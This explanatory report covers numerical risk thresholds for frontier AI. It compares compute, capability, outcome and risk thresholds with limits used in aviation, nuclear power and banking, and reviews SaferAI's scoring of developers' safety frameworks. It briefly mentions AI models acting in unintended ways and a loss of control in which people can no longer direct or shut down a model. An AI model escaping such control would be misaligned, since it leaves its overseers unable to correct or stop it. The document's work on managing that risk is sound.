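# Numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI and why few developers have adopted them

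## Likelihood, severity and the kinds of threshold used for AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each release carries some chance of serious harm. An attacker may use the model to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or the model may act in ways that nobody intended. A company that decides to release a model has therefore accepted some likelihood and severity of harm, even if nobody there has written down a figure. A risk threshold is a written limit, set in advance, on how likely and how severe a harm can be before it is unacceptable. Aviation and nuclear power regulators have used numerical limits for decades. Most AI developers have not adopted them, and specialists disagree about whether they should.

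### Risk, and a limit on risk

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of where AI practice departs from older safety practice, takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards. A risk threshold, which some authors call a risk tolerance, is a limit on acceptable risk that states both likelihood and severity, such as "at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people". "Thousands of deaths" is not a risk threshold because it gives no likelihood.

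Suppose, for example, that each of two models could help someone cause an event that kills 5,000 people. The chance of this in a given year is 1 in 100 with the first model and 1 in 1,000,000 with the second, so the expected toll is 50 deaths a year for the first and 0.005 for the second. Read literally, a policy against models that "could cause thousands of deaths" forbids both, since neither chance is zero. In practice, somebody at the company will judge the second model's chance too small to matter, and will thereby apply a likelihood limit without recording what it was.

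Severity figures without a likelihood are common in this field. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members include the four companies above, cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. This is a sensible way to sort events by size, but it doesn't specify how often such an event would be tolerable.

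A usable threshold also has to name the event and the period its probability refers to, because a company could otherwise truthfully publish very different numbers for the same system. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year. If each conversation has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to harm, and people hold a billion conversations a year, the chance of at least one harmful conversation in the year is about 63%, assuming that the conversations are independent.

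### Four kinds of threshold

Several steps lead from training a model to a death it helps cause: the developer uses computing power, the model gains an ability, someone with bad intentions gets access and uses the ability in a plan, and the plan succeeds. AI policy has four kinds of threshold, based on measurements at different points along this path. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes all four.

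A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and is the type of threshold least directly related to harm. Developers can measure compute easily, and more compute has so far tended to mean more ability, but it is only a rough guide. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which placed the frontier of its time at about 10^25 operations, notes that better data, new model designs and more efficient algorithms can all raise ability without raising compute. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small dangerous model and make evaluators spend time on large harmless ones. Both publications recommend using it only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

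A capability threshold specifies something a model can do and the consequence, usually extra safeguards or a halt. Developers use this kind most. Capability is much more closely tied to harm than compute is, and developers can test for it. But the threshold leaves out everything outside the model, such as who wants to do harm and what else they would need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) concedes that good instructions may not be enough for a would-be biological attacker who has no laboratory or dangerous materials. The wording of these thresholds is also imprecise. Nearly all of the Forum members' biological thresholds depend on whether a model gives non-experts "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, where uplift means the increase in a person's success at a task that comes from using the model. The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge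 for themselves how much is significant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says such phrases identify the right concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

To set an outcome-based threshold, a developer starts by listing outcomes it would regard as intolerable. It then writes threat scenarios that lead to them and assesses whether the model would make one of those scenarios possible where existing tools would not. The Forum traces the approach to Meta's framework of February 2025. Meta's assessment considers how it plans to release the model, so the same model could be rated differently if it ran on the company's own servers than if it were free to download. This accounts for some of the context that a capability alone leaves out. It is hard to write realistic scenarios that cover enough of the possible threats, and even a good scenario does not give the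 probability that it will occur.

Only a risk threshold is defined directly in terms of harm, as a limit on the estimated likelihood of harm of a given severity. It is also the hardest to check, because developers lack a long record of accidents to count and some of the most important failures may be unprecedented.

The table gives one biological danger in all four forms. The numbers are illustrative, and no developer has adopted these exact wordings.

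| Kind | What it measures | The danger written as a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Arithmetic used in training | Training used more than 10^26 operations |
| Capability | What the model can do | The model gives clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen |
| Outcome-based | Whether the model makes a named scenario possible | With the model, a small low-skilled group could make and release a pathogen; with existing tools it could not |
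| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | The model adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills over 1,000 people |

None of these terms has a universally accepted definition, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of expert discussions that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD convened at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Some people, for instance, use "capability threshold" for the ability alone and treat the safeguards as a separate response. The kinds of threshold are also not mutually exclusive. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) concludes that different thresholds should be based on different metrics, and that outsiders should be able to verify them.

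### Numbers, scores and words

Whether a limit concerns risk is separate from whether it uses numbers. Risk managers use three kinds of scale. A quantitative scale uses real units, such as a 1–2% chance per year or €10–20 billion of damage. A qualitative scale uses words such as "unlikely" and "severe". A semi-quantitative scale assigns scores, say from 1 to 5, that rank likelihood or severity without measuring it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts all three. The code's examples range from a one-word rating such as "moderate" to a grid of percentages against euros. "No severe harm may be more than unlikely" is therefore a risk threshold, though a vague one, because readers can interpret "unlikely" very differently.

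Scores look more exact than words and can mislead more. On some five-point scales, each step up means ten times the likelihood or ten times the severity. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score of 9 for a harm rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity, but only 5 for a harm rated 1 and 5. Yet the expected damage is the same, because both pairs of ratings add up to six steps of ten. Percentages avoid this problem, but a single figure can hide how uncertain the estimate is. Participants at the Paris discussions added that precise probabilities can conceal a value judgement about how safe is safe enough.

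### Risk before safeguards, after safeguards, and compared with what

A risk figure also depends on assumptions about safeguards and the rest of the world. Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 in 1,000 without a new model. Releasing the model would raise that chance to 5 in 1,000 without safeguards, or to 2 in 1,000 with them. With safeguards, the model therefore adds 1 in 1,000, which is called its marginal risk after safeguards. Whether that is tolerable depends on the limit and on whether the limit applies to the total risk or only to the risk the model adds.

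Marginal risk is attractive because, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes, it is generally easier to measure than total risk. It also avoids blaming a developer for dangers that already existed. But the result depends on the baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. When the Forum collected its members' biological thresholds in May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021, and Meta included other companies' current frontier models. The same model could stay below a marginal risk threshold on Meta's baseline and exceed it on the other two. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they were using.

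A moving baseline has a further problem, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If a rule barred each new model from raising the risk by more than 10% over what is already on the market, ten releases in a row could each comply and together raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level. A fixed baseline prevents this. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline penalises the careful developer when rivals release with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the world unrelated to AI. Both objections seem fair, but they concern who should bear the burden of a rising total and give no reason to stop measuring it.

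Whether added risk is stated as a percentage or in absolute terms also matters. A 5% rise in deaths means 50,000 more a year from a cause that kills a million people annually, but only one more from a cause that kills 20. Similarly, knowing that a model makes an attack 50% more likely is close to useless without knowing how likely the attack was before. If the chance was 1 in 10, the model has added 1 in 20, which is alarming for any serious attack, but if it was 1 in a million, the model has added only 1 in 2 million. A threshold of "no more than a 5% increase" in every area of risk would therefore permit far more harm in some areas than in others. An absolute threshold, such as added deaths per year or added probability per year of an event of a stated size, avoids this problem.

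### The Seoul commitments

In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, which are developers' own policies for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risk. Thresholds became part of international commitments the following May, at the AI summit in Seoul. The UK government announced there that 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, had agreed to voluntary commitments. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed at the summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

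In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. Each company also agreed to explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. It would proceed with a model only if it judged that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard could achieve that, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

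The text lets companies define thresholds using "model capabilities, estimates of risk, implemented safeguards, deployment contexts" or other relevant factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has breached them. Capability thresholds are hard to reconcile with the promise to keep residual risk below the threshold, because a risk cannot be "below" a capability. Safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests or screening users lower the chance of harm, but they may leave the model's capabilities unchanged. A company that chooses capability thresholds must therefore also judge whether its safeguards are good enough. In the 2025 frameworks, this judgement was qualitative. OpenAI assessed whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Both phrases imply an acceptable level of risk but do not specify it.

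### Three positions

People disagree about whether numerical limits should settle release decisions. Under such limits, a company or regulator would set the highest acceptable likelihood for harm of a given severity, estimate the model's risk and compare the two. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for moving towards testable thresholds that are based on measurable probabilities and linked to harms. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) supply much of the groundwork in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They want developers to trace each path from hazard to harm and quantify the likelihood and severity of that harm.

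Others would base decisions on capability thresholds, with risk estimates as one input among several. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise while risk remains hard to estimate, but says risk thresholds could become a more direct basis for decisions once there are robust methods for estimating it.

The remaining position is that technical tests should stand in for a risk level. A developer sets a pass mark beforehand and checks whether the model meets it, without having to convert the result into a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers already treat their thresholds as tripwires, so that crossing one means "do not release" or "stop development". They caution that such tests measure what a model can do, and that the results alone cannot measure risk.

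## How engineering and finance set numerical risk limits

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and banks already use the kind of limit that advocates of AI risk thresholds propose. The limits look similar, each a small number per hour or per year, but regulators set them in different ways and trust them to different degrees.

### Aviation: one in a billion per flight-hour

The best-known limit in engineering dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for manufacturers, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority started from the view that a severe accident happened about once per million flight-hours. It estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems. All system faults together should therefore cause at most one severe accident per 10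 million hours.

Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against that total proved onerous. The British regulator therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 "failure conditions" that could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

None of the three inputs was precise. The accident rate described the airliners of the day, not how much danger passengers ought to accept. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed under it and its accompanying qualitative rules have proved acceptably safe. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European regulator plans to extend the limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

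A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million flight-hours. Over that time, a failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.09 times. This fits the FAA's verbal version of the limit, "extremely improbable", which means nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of that type.

Less severe failures may happen more often, and each step down in severity raises the permitted probability a hundredfold.

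| Severity of the failure condition | Typical effect | Highest permitted probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, passenger discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
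| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. Engineers instead work out which combinations of smaller failures would cause the catastrophe, and calculate its probability from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a one-hour flight. The chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion, so the design just meets the limit. If there is also a 1 in a million chance that a single event, such as a fire, disables all three, the total is about 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the limit. Almost all of that risk comes from the single event, which the first calculation missed because it assumed that the systems fail independently.

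This weakness explains several of the FAA's restrictions on how manufacturers can use the number. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability, unless any experienced engineer would agree that the failure wouldn't happen. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion also isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Because component data are imprecise, the FAA reads the limit as "on the order of" 1 in a billion and may accept a result up to three times higher.

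The limit also covers only part of what can bring down an aircraft. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify crew errors, so it asks manufacturers to verify that crews will notice a warning and have a reasonable chance of acting on it in time. For complex systems, which nobody can test in every possible state, manufacturers may rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process of writing, checking and tracing requirements, with more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to hazards the FAA calls "statistically controllable", and the FAA states that the figure is not a goal for the overall accident rate.

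### Nuclear power: comparison with other risks, and three bands

The safety goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set two numerical objectives, both derived from the risks people already face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. If about 5 in 10,000 people die in accidents each year, the first objective allows a yearly risk of 5 in 10 million. If about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer each year, the second allows 2 in a million.

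The NRC set these goals in a policy statement, which is not binding in the way a regulation is. They have mainly affected the analysis the NRC does before it orders changes to existing plants. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats this as an unusual case of a regulator using risk thresholds indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. In most industries, companies compare a risk estimate directly with the limit.

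British regulators use two risk limits and focus mostly on the risks between them. Koessler and colleagues report that, for a member of the public near a nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Risks between the two are "tolerable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) explains that people tolerate a risk to secure a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further when possible. Most activities in the British nuclear industry fall in this range.

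Operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The operator weighs the risk that a safety measure would remove against the money, time and trouble the measure would require, and can refuse it only if these are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

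For example, a plant might have 20 years left to run, with each of the 100 people living closest facing a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of dying in an accident. A new filter that halved that chance would prevent 0.05 deaths on average over the 20 years, which is worth £100,000 if a prevented death is valued at £2 million. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the operator would reject any filter that cost more than this. Under ALARP, the operator can refuse the filter only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. ONR has no formula for "gross", but for high risks its starting point is a factor of 10, which came from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. On that basis, the operator would have to install a £600,000 filter but could refuse a £5 million one.

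The outer limits are less strict than their names suggest. Apart from legal limits on radiation doses, the numbers are policy for inspectors, and the legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable applies in all three bands. A plant in the "broadly acceptable" band must still make cheap improvements, although ONR won't usually spend time looking for them. A plant in the "unacceptable" band may sometimes keep running if the operator has no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk soon but has a clear plan to do so later. This applies to some old storage facilities, because the material inside can't be switched off. ONR expects new plants to meet the stricter end of the scale.

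The three bands have spread beyond nuclear power. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) extended them to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), though it had cautioned in an earlier document that the precise limits need not be the same everywhere. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues confirm that industry uses the framework widely but argue that many people use the targets badly.

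Critics of ALARP complain that it has no natural stopping point and "sometimes functions as a ratchet", as quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, pushing risk lower even where the benefit is negligible. A 2025 review for the British government agreed that regulation had become too conservative. It proposed replacing "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate, according to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government has promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and asked an expert panel to examine the framework and report by June 2026. Britain settled the two numbers decades ago, but most plants fall between them, and how much to spend on safety there is still disputed.

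### F-N curves: limits for accidents that kill many people

The limits described so far apply to individual risk, the risk to one person. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012) distinguishes this from group risk, the relationship between how often accidents happen and how many people they harm. The distinction matters for catastrophes because very different group risks can produce the same individual risk. If each of a million people has a 1 in a million yearly risk of death, there could be about one separate death a year, or a 1 in a million yearly chance that everyone dies together.

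An F-N curve displays group risk. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, F, of accidents that kill N *or more* people. Both axes normally increase by factors of ten. Because F includes accidents that kill more than N people, the curve can only stay level or fall as N increases.

Suppose a chemical plant has three possible accidents. One would kill 3 people and happens once in 1,000 years on average, one would kill 30 and happens once in 10,000 years, and one would kill 300 and happens once in 100,000 years. The curve's height at 3 deaths is the sum of all three frequencies, its height at 30 is the sum of the last two, and its height at 300 is the frequency of the largest accident.

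A regulator sets a limit by drawing a line on the same graph, and a plant exceeds the limit if any part of its curve is above the line. HSE proposed in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. That gives one point on the line, and the regulator must also choose a slope. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less likely on the gentler line below, and a hundred times less likely on the steeper one.

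| Deaths (N) | How often the plant kills N or more | Limit on the gentler line | Limit on the steeper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Once in 900 years | Once in 300 years | Once in 18 years |
| 30 | Once in 9,100 years | Once in 3,000 years | Once in 1,800 years |
| 300 | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 30,000 years | Once in 180,000 years |

The plant meets the limit set by the gentler line but fails the steeper one, solely because of its largest accident. Yet each of the three accidents contributes the same average of 0.003 deaths a year. Choosing the steeper line therefore means judging 300 deaths at once to be worse than 300 deaths spread over separate accidents. Dutch regulators long used the steeper slope for hazardous sites. A very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a community, which are reasons to prefer the steeper slope, but risk analysis cannot determine which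 slope to use.

ONR uses a simpler group limit. Its Safety Assessment Principles set targets for the annual chance of accidents that could kill 100 or more people, whether immediately or eventually through cancer. The upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and the lower limit is 1 in 10 million. This is equivalent to checking the F-N curve only at N = 100, so the same limits apply to an accident that kills 100 people and one that kills 10,000.

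### Risk matrices, and what Cox found wrong with them

A risk matrix is a cruder and far more common tool. It divides likelihood and severity into bands and rates each combination. The FAA's table of failure conditions is nearly a risk matrix. It plots severity against probability, and a diagonal line separates acceptable combinations from unacceptable ones. A general-purpose matrix might look like this.

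| Chance in a year | Under 10 deaths | 10 to 99 deaths | 100 to 999 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | Medium | High | Extreme |
| 1% to under 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

To use the matrix, a team estimates each hazard's row and column, reads off the rating, and deals with the "extreme" and "high" hazards first. People with no training in statistics can do this in an afternoon, which is much of its appeal.

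In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objects, among other things, that a matrix can give the same rating to very different risks. The matrix above rates both a 2% chance of 150 deaths and a 50% chance of 90 deaths as "high", although the expected toll is 3 deaths in the first case and 45 in the second. A manager going only by the ratings would have no reason to deal with the second hazard first. Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

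Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. An 11% chance of 110 deaths falls in the top right cell and is rated "extreme", with an expected toll of about 12 deaths. The 50% chance of 90 deaths has an expected toll of 45 but is still rated only "high". A company following the matrix would spend its money on the smaller risk.

Cox found that the errors are worst when severe hazards are rare and frequent ones are mild, which is often the case. In one of his examples, every hazard has a likelihood and a severity between 0 and 1 that add up to 0.75, and the matrix splits each scale into two bands at 0.5. A hazard at 0.375 on both scales falls in the low band on each and gets the lowest rating, while one with likelihood 0.1 and severity 0.65 gets a higher rating. Yet likelihood times severity is about 0.14 for the first hazard and 0.065 for the second. In this example, every hazard with the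 lower rating is a bigger risk than any hazard with the higher rating, so a manager would do better to pick hazards at random than to use the matrix.

Expected deaths are not the only thing that matters, as the steeper F-N line shows. But aversion to large accidents can hardly explain the example above, where the death tolls of 110 and 90 are similar and one accident is more than four times as likely as the other. The errors come from the edges of the bands. Narrower bands make the errors smaller without eliminating them, and a team with good enough data for narrow bands could simply compare the underlying numbers.

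This is less of a problem for the FAA's grid, because the FAA uses it to set a limit for each failure condition, not to rank the conditions. Manufacturers must also support the probability they claim for a catastrophic condition with a detailed analysis. Even so, the top band is "multiple fatalities", so the limit is the same whether the aircraft carries 20 people or 500.

### Finance: the loss a bank should be able to survive

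Banks measure harm in money, and their regulators mostly use probability to set how much capital a bank must hold. A bank may take a risk if it has enough capital to absorb the losses.

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank expects, with a given probability, not to exceed over a given period. A trading desk with a one-day 99% VaR of €10 million should lose more than that on only 1 trading day in 100, or two to three days a year. Supervisors can check the VaR figure by comparing it with actual results over about 250 trading days. Under the Basel rules, a bank whose losses exceed its VaR five or more times in that period faces closer scrutiny and possibly a higher capital requirement.

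VaR doesn't measure how bad the worst days are. An investment with a 0.9% chance of losing €1 billion and otherwise no loss has a 99% VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Two such independent investments have about a 1.8% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is €1 billion. A trader who wanted a low VaR could therefore make many bets that rarely lose but lose heavily when they do, and keep them in separate portfolios.

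Expected shortfall addresses this by averaging the losses in the worst part of the distribution. In the worst 1% of outcomes, the single investment loses €1 billion nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, so its 99% expected shortfall is €900 million. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, has replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall for calculating capital against trading losses. It kept VaR for checking models against daily results. A drawback of expected shortfall is that it depends on the size of the most extreme losses, about which a bank has the least data.

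The same committee had much more difficulty with operational risk, the risk of losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. It includes fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and fines. From 2004 the Basel rules let approved banks use internal models to calculate their own capital requirement for these losses. Each bank had to hold enough capital to cover a year's losses with 99.9% confidence, meaning that losses should exceed that amount in only one year in a thousand. The rules normally required at least five years of the bank's own loss data.

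A bank typically estimated how many losses it would have in a year, fitted a curve to the sizes of past losses, and simulated many thousands of years of losses to find the annual total that only 1 year in 1,000 would exceed. Banks supplemented their own records with other banks' losses and scenarios written by experts.

Suppose a bank has recorded 500 losses above €20,000 over five years, or 100 a year. When losses vary this much in size, a single huge one usually dominates the worst years. The bank therefore has to use those 500 losses to estimate a loss so large that only 1 in 100,000 exceeds it. If it fits a Pareto curve, a standard choice for data with rare extremes, and finds a typical value for how fast the curve falls, sampling error alone would put the estimate anywhere from about €50 million to €230 million. That range assumes the Pareto curve is correct, but another curve could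 fit the 500 losses about equally well and give a very different result.

In 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to withdraw banks' internal models for operational risk. It blamed the models' complexity and the wide variety of modelling practices, which had made banks' figures impossible to compare and eroded confidence in them. In its December 2017 summary of the final reforms, the Committee added that capital for operational risk had been too low to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that losses from events such as misconduct had proved difficult to model. A bank that models its own risk also saves money when its estimate is low, which probably made underestimates more likely.

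The replacement is a formula that every bank uses. It starts from the bank's income and volume of business, then adjusts the result using the bank's average losses over the past ten years, unless a national regulator opts out of this adjustment. Regulators can easily check the inputs, but nobody can infer a probability from the output. The Committee continued to allow internal models for trading losses, where a bank gets a new result every day.

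### What makes the numbers usable

Several conditions have to hold together before limits like these can be of much use. One is that the system has a defined use. When the FAA judges a catastrophe extremely improbable, it assumes that the airline operates and maintains the aircraft by approved procedures. ONR likewise licenses a particular plant on a particular site. Without such boundaries, engineers couldn't list the ways the system might fail.

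Repeated exposure also matters because it lets analysts check a probability against experience. Airlines accumulate millions of flight-hours and traders hundreds of trading days, but nobody can check the estimated probability of a thousand-year loss this way within a career. Data on component failures can partly make up for this. Nuclear engineers have seen few core meltdowns, but they have failure records for pumps, valves and generators, which they combine into an estimate for the whole plant. How well such estimates have matched real accidents is disputed. At a minimum, the method requires that the parts are known, their failure rates are stable and analysts have found the ways parts can fail together.

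Finally, an outside regulator checks the company's work. The FAA decides whether a design complies, ONR scrutinises the operator's case, and bank supervisors compare forecasts with results. Outside review was not enough to make the operational-risk models reliable, because supervisors had no more data on once-in-a-thousand-year losses than the banks did.

Aviation and nuclear regulators also exempt some hazards from numerical limits. The FAA does not apply its probability limits to emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation to determine the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. ONR does not apply its risk framework to sabotage or theft of nuclear material, on the grounds that an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately and can't be assigned a numerical estimate the way many accidents can. Its inspectors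 judge security qualitatively, based on the government's assessment of current threats, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and the harm an attack could cause. Terrorists and criminals who use AI models would also be intelligent adversaries.

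## What AI developers have published about acceptable risk

AI developers have published nothing comparable to the numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power. Several describe how large a harm must be to count as severe, and some now say they estimate its probability. But no developer in the main study of their safety frameworks stated what probability it would accept. Five large developers published new frameworks in 2026, and their rules for accepting risk don't include an acceptable probability either.

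### SaferAI's study of 12 frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, assessed the 12 companies that had kept their promise at Seoul to publish a framework. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as smaller developers such as Cohere, Magic and G42. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

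The researchers derived 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them. For each company and criterion, a researcher looked for relevant passages and gave a score. The scale ran from 0% for no mention to 100%, with 10% for a bare acknowledgement and 50% for a moderately detailed treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two colleagues then checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI published the reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

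Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. They have less to copy in analysing and evaluating risk, where matching the best scores would give only 39%, the lowest of the four areas.

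Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on defining how much risk they would accept, and none reached 25%. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Companies scored higher for describing the harm to avoid, even if only in words. Meta scored 75% on this, OpenAI and xAI at least 50%, and eight of the 12 companies at least 25%. No company scored more than 10% for stating acceptable risk as severity combined with probability. Scores were also close to zero for explaining how the company would set a limit, for example by seeking outside guidance or public input.

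The percentages depend on SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal whose first author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study. A company that has chosen capability thresholds loses marks for not stating a probability, however good its reasons. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that other reviewers rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead.

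SaferAI scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company could have careful internal procedures that it doesn't publish, or could break the promises it has published. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's properties and test results, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

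The finding that no company stated an acceptable probability is much more reliable than any of the scores, because it doesn't depend on how SaferAI weighted its criteria or on whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%. Anyone can check it by searching the 12 documents for such a figure.

### Severity without a probability

Some companies had specified a severity of harm but not an acceptable probability of it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework does not specify how probable such harm would have to be for OpenAI to refuse to release a model.

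xAI came a little closer, because it included a likelihood term, though a vague one. In its framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) focused on requests to its models that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. xAI had no equivalent figure for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model.

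xAI's wording applies to individual requests, and how strict it is depends partly on what counts as "non-trivial". A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe may seem trivial for one request, but 10,000 independent requests a year, each with that risk, would create about a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe.

The two companies also set very different thresholds for severity. An attack that killed 150 people and injured nobody else would count as catastrophic under xAI's definition but would fall well short of OpenAI's "thousands". The terms "severe" and "catastrophic" therefore can't be compared across frameworks without checking how each one defines them.

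Meta described the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams, without putting figures on them. In its 2025 framework, Meta hoped that publishing its approach would encourage research on "the quantification of risks and benefits", and Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for this. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the earlier document in April 2026, omits the phrase. Meta now hopes for better "risk management, assessment, and mitigation", and mentions quantifying risk only in passing, as an imperfect science.

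### Cohere's ratings and NVIDIA's formula

The developers whose methods look most like ordinary risk assessment did not score well in SaferAI's study. Cohere came last, though it rates both the likelihood and the severity of potential harms from "low" to "very high" and had the best score of any company, 75%, for giving priority to the most severe and probable risks. NVIDIA, which scored 16% overall, defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability.

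NVIDIA's formula resembles a method that engineers have long used to find weak points in a design. They rate how often a fault will occur, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to notice, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. In a hypothetical example (not NVIDIA's), a catastrophic misuse rated 1 for likelihood, 10 for severity and 3 for difficulty of detection would score 30, while a common but minor fault rated 8, 2 and 4 would score 64. Engineers would therefore deal with the minor fault first, which may be sensible when they are deciding how to spend the next month's time.

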